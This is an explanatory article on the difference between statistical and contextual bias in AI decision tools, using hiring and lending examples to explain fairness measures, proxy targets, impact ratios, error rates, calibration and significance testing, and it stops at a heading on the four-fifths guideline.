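# Statistical bias and contextual bias in AI: what separates them and how each is detected

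## What statistical bias and contextual bias mean

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that a system systematically treats some people worse than others. Employers, banks, hospitals and courts use AI to rank and sort people, so lawyers and social scientists study this bias alongside engineers. Two broad kinds recur in their work. Statistical bias is a measurable systematic error or group difference in a system's data or outputs. Contextual bias is unfairness that comes from the assumptions, goals, omissions and social setting behind a system, and the system's standard measurements may not show it.

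A single hiring tool can have both statistical and contextual bias. Suppose a chain of shops buys software to screen applicants for manager jobs. The vendor trained the software on the chain's old personnel records to predict which applicants would still be with the company after two years, and added a timed online puzzle. In the first year, 120 of the 400 applicants under 40 get an interview (30%), compared with 30 of the 200 applicants aged 40 or over (15%). This gap is a statistical bias, and anyone who has the list of applicants can calculate it in a few minutes.

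The same tool also has contextual biases, which are harder to see. Some of the chain's best managers left early because they had small children and could not manage when head office changed their shifts at short notice. They look like failures in the records, so the software marks down applicants who resemble them. An applicant with a hand tremor runs out of time on the puzzle, although the job does not require speed with a mouse. Perhaps three applicants all year have a condition like that, and none of them has told the company, so there is no rate to compare. The chain and the vendor assumed that staying two years meant being good at the job and that everyone could do the puzzle, without intending to exclude anyone.

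American law already has a category for cases like that of the applicant with the tremor. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) explain that claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern "screen out", in which a person does badly on a test because of a disability and loses a job opportunity as a result. They warn that checking whether disabled and non-disabled groups perform equally well can miss screen out, and that closing the gap between the groups will not necessarily prevent it.

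In *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a hiring tool that favours young applicants. They call the tool biased because its results lean one way, but they would call it discriminatory only if nothing about the job and its setting justified hiring more young people than old. The ratio of young to old hires doesn't show whether such a justification exists.

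### Groups, constructs and proxies

A protected group is a group of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. These traits vary by country and statute. People also belong to several groups at once, which complicates the choice of groups to compare. For example, a tool might treat women and older applicants tolerably overall but treat older women badly.

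A construct is something one wants to know but cannot observe directly. For the chain of shops, it is the ability to run a shop. The personnel file doesn't record that ability, so the vendor had the software predict something the file does record, two years of service. Two years of service is a proxy target, which is a recorded quantity that a system predicts in place of the construct. A proxy target can be a poor measure of the construct. *Bias Mitigation*, a guide for project teams from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gives the example of a model that uses past arrests to measure criminality. Arrests also reflect where the police patrol and whom they stop, so a model that predicts arrests very accurately may still be wrong about crime.

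Proxy targets are easy to confuse with what Ferrer and colleagues call proxy attributes. A proxy attribute is an input that correlates strongly with a protected trait, as weightlifting ability does with gender or a home address can with ethnicity. Deleting the "sex" column does little good if such inputs remain, because they let group membership back into the prediction. A badly chosen proxy target instead makes the system predict the wrong thing for everybody, and the mistake harms some groups more than others.

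### What people mean by statistical bias

For a statistician, bias is a property of an estimation method:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

Here E[estimate] is the average of the estimates from repeating the whole procedure on many fresh samples. A textbook example is variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Suppose the true variance in managers' length of service is 100. A researcher picks five managers at random, calculates their mean and averages their squared distances from it. Over many such draws, these estimates average 80, because a sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The bias is 80 − 100, or −20. Random error, by contrast, may push any one estimate up or down but balances out over many draws.

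Calling an estimator biased in this narrow sense is not a criticism, and people often choose biased estimators deliberately. The expected squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance. An unbiased method with a variance of 25 therefore has an expected squared error of 25, while a method with a bias of 2 and a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 2² + 9 = 13, which makes it the better choice. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives this trade-off as a reason to welcome some algorithmic bias, especially when samples are small.

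The formula also doesn't measure bias within groups unless someone applies it to each group separately. For example, the shop software might overestimate the stay of every applicant under 40 by three months and underestimate that of every older applicant by six months. With 400 younger applicants and 200 older ones, the errors would cancel, and the average error across all applicants would be zero.

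Engineers often use the term differently, for data that do not resemble the people or situations the system will encounter. Schwartz and colleagues make such unrepresentative samples central to their statistical category, and stress that the resulting errors can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent. The chain may have employed hardly any managers over 50 in the years its records cover, so the software has little data for assessing applicants of that age. Whether data are representative depends on what they are meant to represent. Danks and London describe a self-driving car whose training data all come from Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic but a good deal relative to traffic across the United States, where its makers want it to drive.

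Differences in outcomes between groups, like the 30% and 15% in the hiring example, need not involve an error in the statistician's sense. Danks and London cite American figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both numbers are far from women's share of the population, but whether either reflects a wrong depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and on how people came to hold them. Danks and London allow that the engineering figure may deserve more suspicion, given the history of workplace discrimination against women.

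Unrepresentative data and unequal outcomes often go together, but either can occur alone. If the chain did drive out its older managers, the scores will reflect that history even when the sample of its records is perfectly representative. Too little data on older applicants could make their individual scores little better than guesses, even if they get interviews at the same rate as everyone else.

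The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has defined bias in two ways. Schwartz and colleagues quote a definition about how far a reference value departs from the truth. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) cites a 2022 definition about systematic differences in the treatment of people, groups or objects. When contrasted with contextual bias, statistical bias includes both unrepresentative data and group differences in outcomes. Estimator bias is best treated as a separate term.

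### The broad and the narrow sense of contextual bias

Contextual bias in the broad sense can begin before anyone has collected any data. Schwartz and colleagues describe a pre-design stage at which an organisation frames a problem, decides what the AI is for, and concludes or assumes that the problem needs AI. They pay particular attention to who makes these choices. At the chain of shops, head office bought a tool to find applicants who would put up with the shifts, when it could have asked why managers were leaving.

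A system can be biased in this sense and still work exactly as its makers intended. The Alan Turing Institute notes that an AI project can carry forward past patterns of discrimination, which it calls historical bias, even when the system is highly accurate and reliable. Accuracy is measured against a target, so if the target has an injustice built into it, a more accurate model reproduces that injustice more closely.

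Some authors use "contextual bias" in a much narrower sense. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists nine sources of bias by the stage at which each enters a system, and it places contextual bias at deployment. There the term means that a model trained on data from one context is used in another and performs worse for certain groups. The report's example is an English-only model used in a multilingual setting. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the report calls nearly the same thing deployment bias, and Danks and London had named it transfer context bias in 2017. "Context mismatch" is a plainer name, and using it reserves "contextual bias" for the broad sense.

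Context mismatch falls within the broad sense of contextual bias, since somebody assumed that the new setting was enough like the old one. It is also the easiest part of contextual bias to measure. An assessor can run the English-only model on questions from speakers of other languages and count the mistakes. But such a count can miss part of the problem, as in another of Danks and London's examples, where a healthcare system moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The patients differ, so the predictions will be off, and a test on local records would show by how much. But the system may also allocate care as if the clinic had the hospital's staff and equipment. Testing the predictions would not reveal this, so someone who knows the clinic would have to point it out.

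Whether an error comes from context mismatch or unrepresentative data can depend on the system's intended use. Suppose a car trained only on American roads drives on the wrong side of the road in Britain. If its makers built it for the United States, the error is a context mismatch, and the fault lies with whoever shipped it to Britain. If they built it for the whole world, Danks and London would say that the training data were at fault. The car and its errors are the same in both cases, so an assessor needs a record of what the makers meant the system to do, which Danks and London say makers often never state.

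### The classifications behind the pair

The division into statistical and contextual bias condenses several older, longer lists. The earliest influential one comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 sorted bias in computer systems into three categories. Pre-existing bias comes from society and its institutions, or from the attitudes of the people who build the system. Technical bias comes from the limits and workings of the technology. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the surrounding society differ from what the designers expected. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, which excludes consistent errors that harm nobody and one-off injustices.

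Danks and London dropped the requirement that bias be unfair. They define bias as any deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind. One system can meet one standard and fail another. They imagine an algorithm that will allocate healthcare in a population whose present state is unjust. Its developers might deliberately train it on data showing the distribution they want instead of the one that exists. The algorithm would then be statistically biased in order to be morally unbiased.

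NIST's 2022 classification divides AI bias into systemic, statistical and human bias. Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some groups, often without conscious prejudice, because people follow the existing rules. Human bias covers the mental shortcuts of everyone involved, from the team that picks the data to the clerk who trusts a score too much. The Alan Turing Institute similarly refers to social, statistical and cognitive biases, but groups the biases it lists under world biases, data biases, and biases of design, development and deployment.

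| Classification | Closest to statistical bias | Closest to contextual bias | Fits neither side well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Technical | Pre-existing | Emergent: some cases show up as measurable errors, others as a clash with users' values |
| Danks and London | Deviation from a statistical standard | Deviation from a moral standard | Deviation from a legal standard: some legal tests compare group rates, others ask why one person lost out |
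| Schwartz and colleagues (NIST) | Statistical and computational | Systemic | Human: the builders' assumptions are contextual, but a user's misreading of a score is a separate error |
| Alan Turing Institute | Statistical ("data biases") | Social ("world biases") | Cognitive; the design and deployment heading mixes both kinds |

All four distinguish faults in data and calculation from faults in society or its norms. Agreement over 26 years among authors from different fields is a fair reason to think the distinction is real. Danks and London's categories match the others least closely because they are standards for judging bias rather than sources of it, so a single case can fall under all of them.

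The classifications differ most in where they place the choice of what to measure (the proxy target). Schwartz and colleagues list measurement bias under the statistical heading, along with emergent bias. The Alan Turing Institute lists measurement bias, and the related choice of a label for the system to predict, under design. Both placements are reasonable. A poor proxy causes harm through the data, and where a better measure exists, one can calculate how far off the proxy is. But the vendor's decision to predict two years of service was a judgement about what makes a good manager, and nothing in the personnel file could show it to be mistaken. On the definitions given at the start, the choice of proxy target is contextual, and any group difference it produces is statistical.

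### How researchers use the word

*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find out what AI researchers mean by bias. The team searched computer science databases and conference proceedings for "bias" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and found 16,464 papers. Removing duplicates, papers not in English, older work and papers without AI terms left 6,520. The team then ran topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, on the abstracts and found 39 topics. They discarded 15 that did not reappear reliably when they repeated the run, and human coders removed six more as incoherent or irrelevant.

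The researchers grouped the remaining 18 topics into four themes: algorithmic bias (five topics), application-specific bias (six), data bias (four), and social and ethical bias (three). Across these themes they saw two conceptions of bias. In the technical conception, bias is a persistent departure from accuracy, which better mathematics can reduce. In the sociotechnical conception, it is a departure from fairness between social groups, and it arises from the interaction between a technology and its social surroundings. Jarrahi and colleagues note that the technical conception is sometimes called statistical bias, and they describe the sociotechnical one as a broader, contextual definition. Their wording is very close to the pair of terms used here.

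Much of what they found has nothing to do with unfairness. In a neural network, a bias is a number that training adjusts to improve the model. In magnetic resonance imaging, the "bias field" is a smooth false signal that distorts the scan. Researchers who model human sight include a "center bias" because people tend to look at the middle of a picture. Designers of search algorithms add a bias to steer the search towards promising answers. Only one of the 18 topics is directly about discrimination by race, gender and similar traits.

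The study is better evidence that usage varies than that it splits cleanly in two. Jarrahi and colleagues searched for a word, so they collected papers that used it in any technical sense, and they read abstracts, where authors seldom explain their terms. The sorting is also rough in places. They put the data theme on the sociotechnical side, yet two of its four topics concern training image-recognition networks and tuning search algorithms, and they say researchers in those areas tend to pay little attention to how anyone will use the result. They also say that the mapping is not rigid and that many topics blend the two conceptions.

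There is no agreed definition of "bias", or of statistical and contextual bias as a pair. Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) includes unjust, inaccurate and merely disparate results in one definition. Emory and Grossman, who write for lawyers and judges, distinguish statistical from discriminatory bias but hold that all discriminatory bias is also statistical. The applicant with the tremor is hard to fit into that view. In principle, the puzzle does make a systematic error about people like her, but no figures the chain of shops has would reveal it. The loose vocabulary also makes debate harder. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on the concept of bias, describes debates between AI researchers and scholars of technology as often acrimonious, with each side talking past the other.

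## What the distinction adds

A lending example shows why it helps to separate statistical from contextual bias, even without agreed definitions. A lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups. In group A, 800 (80%) repaid in full, and in group B, 600 (60%) did. The lender wants a model that predicts repayment, and it will approve new applicants from each group at that group's predicted repayment rate.

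One model predicts 80% for group A and 60% for group B. It has no estimator bias, because its average prediction matches the repayment rate in each group. But its impact ratio, B's approval rate divided by A's, is 0.75, where 1 would mean equal approval rates. Another model predicts 70% for everyone. Its impact ratio is 1, but its predictions are 10 points too low for A and 10 points too high for B. If the next 1,000 applicants from each group repay at the same rates as before, the lender will refuse at least 100 people in A who would have repaid and lend to at least 100 in B who will not repay.

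In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro use lending to argue against requiring equal approval rates across groups. When repayment rates differ between groups, that requirement rules out even a perfect predictor, which would approve exactly the people who will repay. They think such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it represents the actual outcome. This argument is persuasive if the outcome is a fact about the borrowers alone, but less so if the lender helped to cause it.

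Suppose the lender charged A's borrowers 8% interest and B's 18%. On a five-year loan of $10,000, the monthly payments would be about $203 and $254. Some of the people in B who defaulted could have managed the lower payment, so the 60% would be accurate, but the lender would have partly caused it. The same figure could have other explanations. A factory that employed many of B's borrowers may have closed. Or the lender may have written off B's loans after one missed payment and A's after three, in which case some of the "defaulters" would have caught up. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and no calculation on the repayment and approval figures can show which is true.

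Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint distribution of the prediction, the actual outcome and the protected group, meaning how often each combination occurs. Two situations with different causes can have the same joint distribution, so every oblivious test gives them the same result, even though people might judge one fair and the other unfair. An assessor could learn more by adding a column for the interest rate, but somebody has to suspect the interest rate first. Hardt and colleagues say that going beyond oblivious tests requires subjective interpretation or assumptions about particular inputs, which they wanted to avoid.

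### The construct, the record and the decision

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) offers a formal way to locate the problem. It describes a decision as a passage through three "spaces", each a set of points with distances between them, so that similar people lie close together. The construct space contains the qualities the decision should be based on. The observed space contains the recorded information about those qualities. The decision space contains the results, which may be predictions or yes-or-no answers. For the lender, the construct space holds how reliably each person would repay on ordinary terms, the observed space holds repayment records, incomes and debts, and the decision space holds the predicted rates.

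Their definition of fairness concerns individuals. A procedure f is fair if, for any two people x and y,

distance(x, y) ≤ ε in the construct space implies distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′ in the decision space,

where ε and ε′ are small tolerances. People who are alike in the ways that matter should get similar decisions. For groups, Friedler and colleagues define "group skew", which is roughly how much the distances between groups change from one space to the next, divided by how much the distances within groups change. Skew between the construct and observed spaces is "structural bias". Skew between the observed and decision spaces is "direct discrimination", a technical label that does not match the legal term.

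A simplified version of the lending case needs only the gap between the groups' averages, in percentage points:

| | If the higher interest rate caused the whole gap | If the gap would exist on equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Construct space | 0 | 20 |
| Observed space | 20 | 20 |
| Decisions of the 80/60 model | 20 | 20 |
| Decisions of the 70/70 model | 0 | 0 |

In the left column, the record distorts the groups' true positions, and the 80/60 model reproduces the distortion. The 70/70 model introduces a second distortion that cancels the first. In the right column, the 80/60 model distorts nothing, while the 70/70 model removes a real difference, which disadvantages A's borrowers. The two columns differ only in the top row, for which the lender has no data.

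An impact ratio describes only a system's decisions, and an accuracy test compares those decisions with the recorded outcomes. Contextual inquiry examines how the construct, meaning the quality the record is supposed to measure, was turned into that record, which neither test covers. Statistical repairs have the same limit. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) presents FAIM, a method for trading off conflicting fairness criteria, and acknowledges that it can correct skewed measurements only if the recorded outcomes are close to the truth.

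Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim that a system is fair rests on an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues name two common ones. "What you see is what you get" means that the record is a good guide to the construct. It supports giving similar decisions to people with similar records, although a yes-or-no decision will still treat two nearly identical applicants differently if they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. "We're all equal" means that the groups do not differ in the construct space, and it supports equal results for the groups. Evidence can inform either assumption. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research on questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, that found some verbal questions worked differently for African-American students, which is evidence of a distorted record.

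The three spaces do not distinguish between all kinds of history. Suppose employers have long paid B's members less for the same work, so they really are less able to repay a loan on any terms. The record is then correct, but their lower ability results from an injustice. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) adds an earlier "potential space" for what people could have become. It calls inequalities that arise between potential and actual ability "life's bias", and those that arise in recording ability "measurement bias".

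Hertweck and colleagues argue that a lender should not always equalise approval rates, even when either bias is unjust. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) suggests one reason, which is that the fairness of a distribution also depends on how useful the outcome is to the people who receive it and on their moral claim to it. A loan that a badly paid borrower cannot repay may leave that borrower worse off, even if the low pay is unjust.

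### Bias as a broken symmetry

*AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) follows the philosopher Thomas Kelly in defining bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Each of the lender's models meets one such standard and violates another. The 80/60 model preserves the symmetry between a model and the thing it represents, but breaks the symmetry between the treatment of one group and the treatment of another. The 70/70 model does the reverse.

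Waters and Honenberger prefer this definition to Danks and London's "deviation from a standard", under which every crime would count as a bias. Their definition also explains why people can call a coin biased without blaming anyone. They consider an asymmetry objectionable when it makes a system inaccurate, leads to unfair treatment, or departs from a sound procedure. They recommend that anyone who alleges bias specify which symmetry the system breaks and why that matters in the particular case. This would prevent some of the arguments in which each side is talking about a different symmetry. It would not settle the lending case, because under their definition the relevant symmetry depends on context.

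Context can also affect accuracy. In one of Waters and Honenberger's examples, a lender trains a model on American repayment data from 1931 to 2023 and ignores the discrimination against women and non-white borrowers that shaped those repayments. They find this acceptable if the purpose is to describe the past, but potentially unfair if it is to predict the future. The same is true of the 80/60 model. If the lender starts charging everyone 8% and B's repayment rate rises to 80%, a model that had no estimator bias will be 20 points too low for B. Someone who knew about the interest rates could have predicted this error, but an accuracy test on the old records would not have revealed it.

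### What abstraction leaves out

Computer scientists learn to use abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring where the inputs came from. Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that abstraction removes the information needed to judge fairness. In their view, fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment or criminal justice, and a model is only one component of such a system.

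"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" distinguishes three frames. In the algorithmic frame, engineers evaluate how well a model links its inputs to the labels it should predict, and fairness cannot be defined. In the data frame, they also examine the inputs and outputs, including who belongs to which group. An impact ratio belongs in this frame because it depends on group membership. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions around the model.

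Selbst and colleagues illustrate the difference with software that scores defendants for judges deciding on pretrial release. Its makers might guarantee that certain thresholds keep the racial disparity below a given figure. But judges do not consistently follow the scores, so the guarantee may not hold for their decisions. The lender could have the same problem. If its loan officers overrule one in ten of the 70/70 model's approvals for B and none for A, the approval rates become 63% for B and 70% for A, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.9. The lender can easily measure this gap by counting the officers' decisions instead of the model's.

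A narrow frame can also make a problem look like a dilemma. The lender seems to have to choose between an accurate model and an equal one, and many researchers treat such choices as a trade-off to solve mathematically. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) describes this approach as an example of what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap, which means failing to model the whole system in which fairness is at stake. In the lending case, the trade-off may exist only because the interest rates are unequal. If the unequal rates caused the whole gap, the lender could equalize them and accurately predict 80% for both groups.

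Selbst and colleagues accept that abstraction is essential to computer science and that no one could model every person and institution around a system. They suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical ones. They argue from examples and earlier sociology of technology, which shows that narrow frames can miss unfairness but not how often they do.

### Whether the distinction collapses

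A critic could reply that statistical bias is perhaps just contextual bias expressed as a number, because every measurement of bias already contains contextual choices. Someone chose to compare A with B rather than, say, older borrowers with younger ones, and someone decided that only full repayment counts. The form of the comparison is also a choice. The repayment rates give a ratio of 0.75, but the same records show that B's borrowers default twice as often as A's (40% against 20%). Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, deny that bias is an intrinsic or universally objective property and hold that it has meaning only relative to goals or references.

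The critic is right about the choices, and an assessor who reports 0.75 without stating them has left out part of the result. But once people have agreed on the choices, anyone who calculates correctly from the records will get 0.75, and a recount will catch any error. A recount can't show whether the lender had a good reason to charge B more. The result from Hardt and colleagues establishes exactly where this limit lies for any test that uses only predictions, outcomes and groups. The limit moves when the lender starts recording something new, so the distinction sorts questions by the evidence needed to answer them rather than sorting faults permanently into two kinds.

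Waters and Honenberger defend their own overlapping categories in a similar way. The same act can violate both a legal right and a human right, and knowing which rights it violated still helps to determine the response. In the lending case, an analyst can correct a miscounted default, but only the people who set prices can change an interest rate.

Another objection is that a contextual bias matters little if it never changes an outcome. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*, note that unwanted biases do not always lead to unfair outcomes. Suppose the lender's designers assumed that everyone owns a smartphone, and every applicant this year did own one. No applicant has lost a loan because of the assumption. The objection is sound to the extent that an assessor with three weeks for the whole job should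 spend most of them on problems that have already caused people to lose loans.

But it is difficult to know that an outcome never changed. If people can apply only through an app, those without a smartphone never become applicants, so the harm to them won't appear in the lender's records. Procedure can also matter in itself. As Selbst and colleagues point out, an employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, even if firing the same person for another reason would have been legal. This second reply covers fewer cases than the first, because a careless assumption about smartphones is not much like a racist dismissal. If the assumption excluded nobody, there would be little to object to.

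### The order of work for an assessor

For a system not yet built, Selbst and colleagues recommend starting with the social setting and asking whether the problem calls for technology at all. An assessor usually arrives later, when the system already exists and has produced records. Measuring first then makes sense, because it takes little effort and shows where to look. If the assessor of the lending model finds a ratio of 0.75, the next step is to find out what happened to group B. A ratio of 1 is no reason to stop, because the 70/70 model would also have that ratio.

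The next step is to question the measurement. When one group in a dataset has worse outcomes, Waters and Honenberger suggest checking first whether the sample is unrepresentative, then whether the records contain errors, and only then treating the difference as real and asking whether it is fair. For the lender, this means checking whether the records omit any borrowers and whether the same write-off rule applied to both groups' loans.

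If the gap remains, the assessor examines the organisation and its setting. The people who set prices can explain why B paid 18%, loan officers can describe when they overrule the model, and borrowers may know things that neither group does. American employment law similarly considers numbers first and then reasons. Selbst and colleagues explain that regulators' guidelines treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a first step. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

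Finally, the assessor uses the inquiry's findings to measure again. Suppose the lender cuts B's interest rate to 8%, and 760 of the next 1,000 borrowers from B repay, while A's repayment rate stays at 80%. If the new borrowers resemble the old ones in other respects, the higher interest rate accounted for 16 points of the 20-point gap. The model still predicts 60% for B, which is now 16 points too low, so it needs retraining. The assessor has to look for another cause for the remaining four points.

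## Measuring differences between groups

Measuring differences between groups involves identifying who is in the data, computing the rates for each group, estimating how much chance could have changed those rates, and deciding which difference matters. A mistake in the first step carries through to the last, even if the calculations are correct.

Suppose an employer hired 2,000 people without software, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and recorded a year later who had done well. An assessor now runs a screening tool on their old applications. The tool would have selected 300 people from A (30%) and 225 from B (22.5%), so its impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75. Because the employer hired everyone, the assessor also knows which of the people the tool would have rejected did well. Most employers lack this information because they have no performance records for applicants they rejected.

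### Who is in the data

The assessor starts by comparing the data with the people the tool will be used on. If group B makes up half of the old records but a tenth of this year's applicants, any average over the records gives group B's results too much weight.

The assessor next compares the label, here "did well". In A, 400 people did well, and in B, 300 did, so the base rates are 40% and 30%. A difference in base rates affects nearly every later measure, so the assessor should ask where it came from. Perhaps different supervisors rated the two groups, or one group worked the busier shifts. A measurement can also be more accurate for one group than for another. Barr and colleagues give the example that men in healthcare settings underreport pain on average compared with women, so the same answer on a pain scale can mean different amounts of pain. A label may also measure the wrong thing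 for everyone, and comparing groups will not reveal this.

Missing data is seldom random. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019), cited by Barr and colleagues, observed that missing entries tend to come from fields that correlate strongly with protected groups. Some people leave a question blank because they fear the answer will count against them. Deleting every incomplete record can therefore remove much of one group. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues preferred to fill each gap with the average or most common value, which keeps those people in the data but may make them look more typical than they are.

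The missing entry is often group membership. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 people never stated their group, and the tool would have selected 50 of them. Among the rest, it selected 275 of 900 in A and 200 of 900 in B, so B's selection rate was 0.73 times A's. If the 50 selected people belong to B and the other 150 to A, the true ratio is 1.00. If the 50 belong to A and the 150 to B, it is 0.56. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the ratio can depend on the tenth of people who didn't state their group.

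In 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies gave American employers an official reason to collect group data by issuing the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the EEOC's 2024 text, employers should keep hiring records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups. If an employer has not kept these records and employs fewer members of a group than expected given the labour market, the agencies may infer that its hiring process harms that group.

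That pressure is weakening. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces, and *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December to end the collection. A separate EEOC plan would drop the guidelines' record-keeping rules. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) advises employers to keep collecting the data anyway, because workers and state agencies can still bring claims.

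### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

Each person in the example falls into one of four cells. True positives (TP) are people the tool would have selected who did well, and false positives (FP) are people it would have selected who did not. False negatives (FN) are people the tool would have rejected who did well, and true negatives (TN) are people it would have rejected who did not. Group A has 240 TP, 60 FP, 160 FN and 540 TN. Group B has 180 TP, 45 FP, 120 FN and 655 TN.

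| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) ÷ everyone | 40% | 30% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 30% | 22.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 10% | 6.4% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ everyone | 78% | 83.5% |

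B's lower selection rate suggests that the tool disadvantages B. The false negative rates suggest equal treatment, because the tool overlooks 40% of the people who did well in each group. Accuracy is higher for B, mainly because the tool correctly rejects more people in B. An assessor who reported only accuracy by group would give the impression that B does better.

Barr and colleagues set out the names researchers use for equality on each measure. Statistical parity means equal selection rates. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, where the true positive rate is 1 − FNR. Equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates, and predictive parity requires a prediction to be right equally often in each group. Assessors report departures from these as ratios or as differences in percentage points.

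Which error is harmful depends on the decision. In hiring, a false negative means a capable applicant doesn't get the job. When a tool predicts crime, a positive prediction counts against the person, so a false positive may keep a harmless person in jail.

Many tools produce a score rather than a yes or no, and calibration tests whether the score means the same thing in each group. For every score s, a calibrated tool satisfies

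P(did well | score = s, group A) = P(did well | score = s, group B).

Suppose 50 people in group A and 40 in group B scored 7 out of 10, and 35 of those in A and 28 of those in B did well. Both rates are 70%, so the tool passes at that score, and the assessor repeats the comparison at every other score. Each comparison includes only people with the same score, so a calibration check needs far more people than a comparison of selection rates. With 40 people, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Barr and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the rate must also match the score, so 70% of people with a predicted chance of 70% should have the outcome. A tool that overstated everyone's chances equally would pass the looser test but fail the stricter one.

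### How much of the gap could be chance

A different 2,000 people would have produced slightly different rates. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. For an impact ratio, a standard approximation is

interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × SE), with SE = √(1/a − 1/n_A + 1/b − 1/n_B),

where a and b are the numbers selected from each group, and n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups. In the example, SE is 0.076 and the interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.87. It excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. It includes 0.8, however, so the data do not establish that the true ratio is below the four-fifths mark that American regulators have used.

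If B had only 40 members and the tool selected nine, the ratio would still be 0.75, but SE would be 0.297 and the interval would run from about 0.42 to 1.34. B's selection rate might be less than half of A's, or about a third higher.

Raghavan and Kim make the same point with two firms in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024). One firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. At both firms, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have indicated a disadvantage to men instead.

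In such cases, courts often use Fisher's exact test, which compares the result with what would happen if the jobs went to applicants at random. At the smaller firm, women would then get two or fewer of the five jobs half the time. At the larger firm, they would get 20 or fewer of the 50 jobs about 7% of the time. That is still above the usual 5% cut-off, but the larger firm's gap is much better evidence than the smaller firm's.

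A gap that isn't statistically significant isn't evidence of equal treatment, because the sample may be too small. If the true selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, an assessor needs about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. In very large samples, even a small gap can be significant. With 100,000 people in each group, rates of 30% and 29% would differ far more than chance could explain, but somebody would still have to decide whether one percentage point matters. It can, since it represents 1,000 people.

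### Small groups and repeated tests

Small samples are hard to avoid when people are grouped by several protected characteristics at once. Combining two sexes, five racial and ethnic groups and three age bands gives 30 groups, so 2,000 applicants would average about 67 per group. Some groups will have fewer than ten.

The impact ratio is particularly unreliable here because it divides by the highest rate. If ten groups of 40 all have the same 30% chance of selection, luck alone will typically lift the top group's rate to around 41%. A group selected at exactly 30% then has a ratio of 0.73. An assessor can reduce this problem by comparing each group with everyone else combined, or with a large group chosen in advance.

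More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If an assessor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple correction divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.25%. The gap between 300 and 225 selections is still significant at that level, since chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 7,000 trials. But the correction also makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect, and these already had little chance of reaching the 5% level. A reasonable compromise is to name a few comparisons before looking at the data, and to treat any other gap as a lead to check on new applicants.

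When numbers are small, the 1978 guidelines also suggest adding evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. If the tool selected nine of 40 people from B and 300 of 1,000 from A every month, a year's figures would narrow the interval from 0.42–1.34 to about 0.63–0.89. This works only if the tool stays the same. If the vendor updates its model in June, the assessor has to treat the two half-years separately. People may also be tempted to test every month while they wait and stop at the first significant result, which again raises the risk of false alarms.

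### The four-fifths guideline

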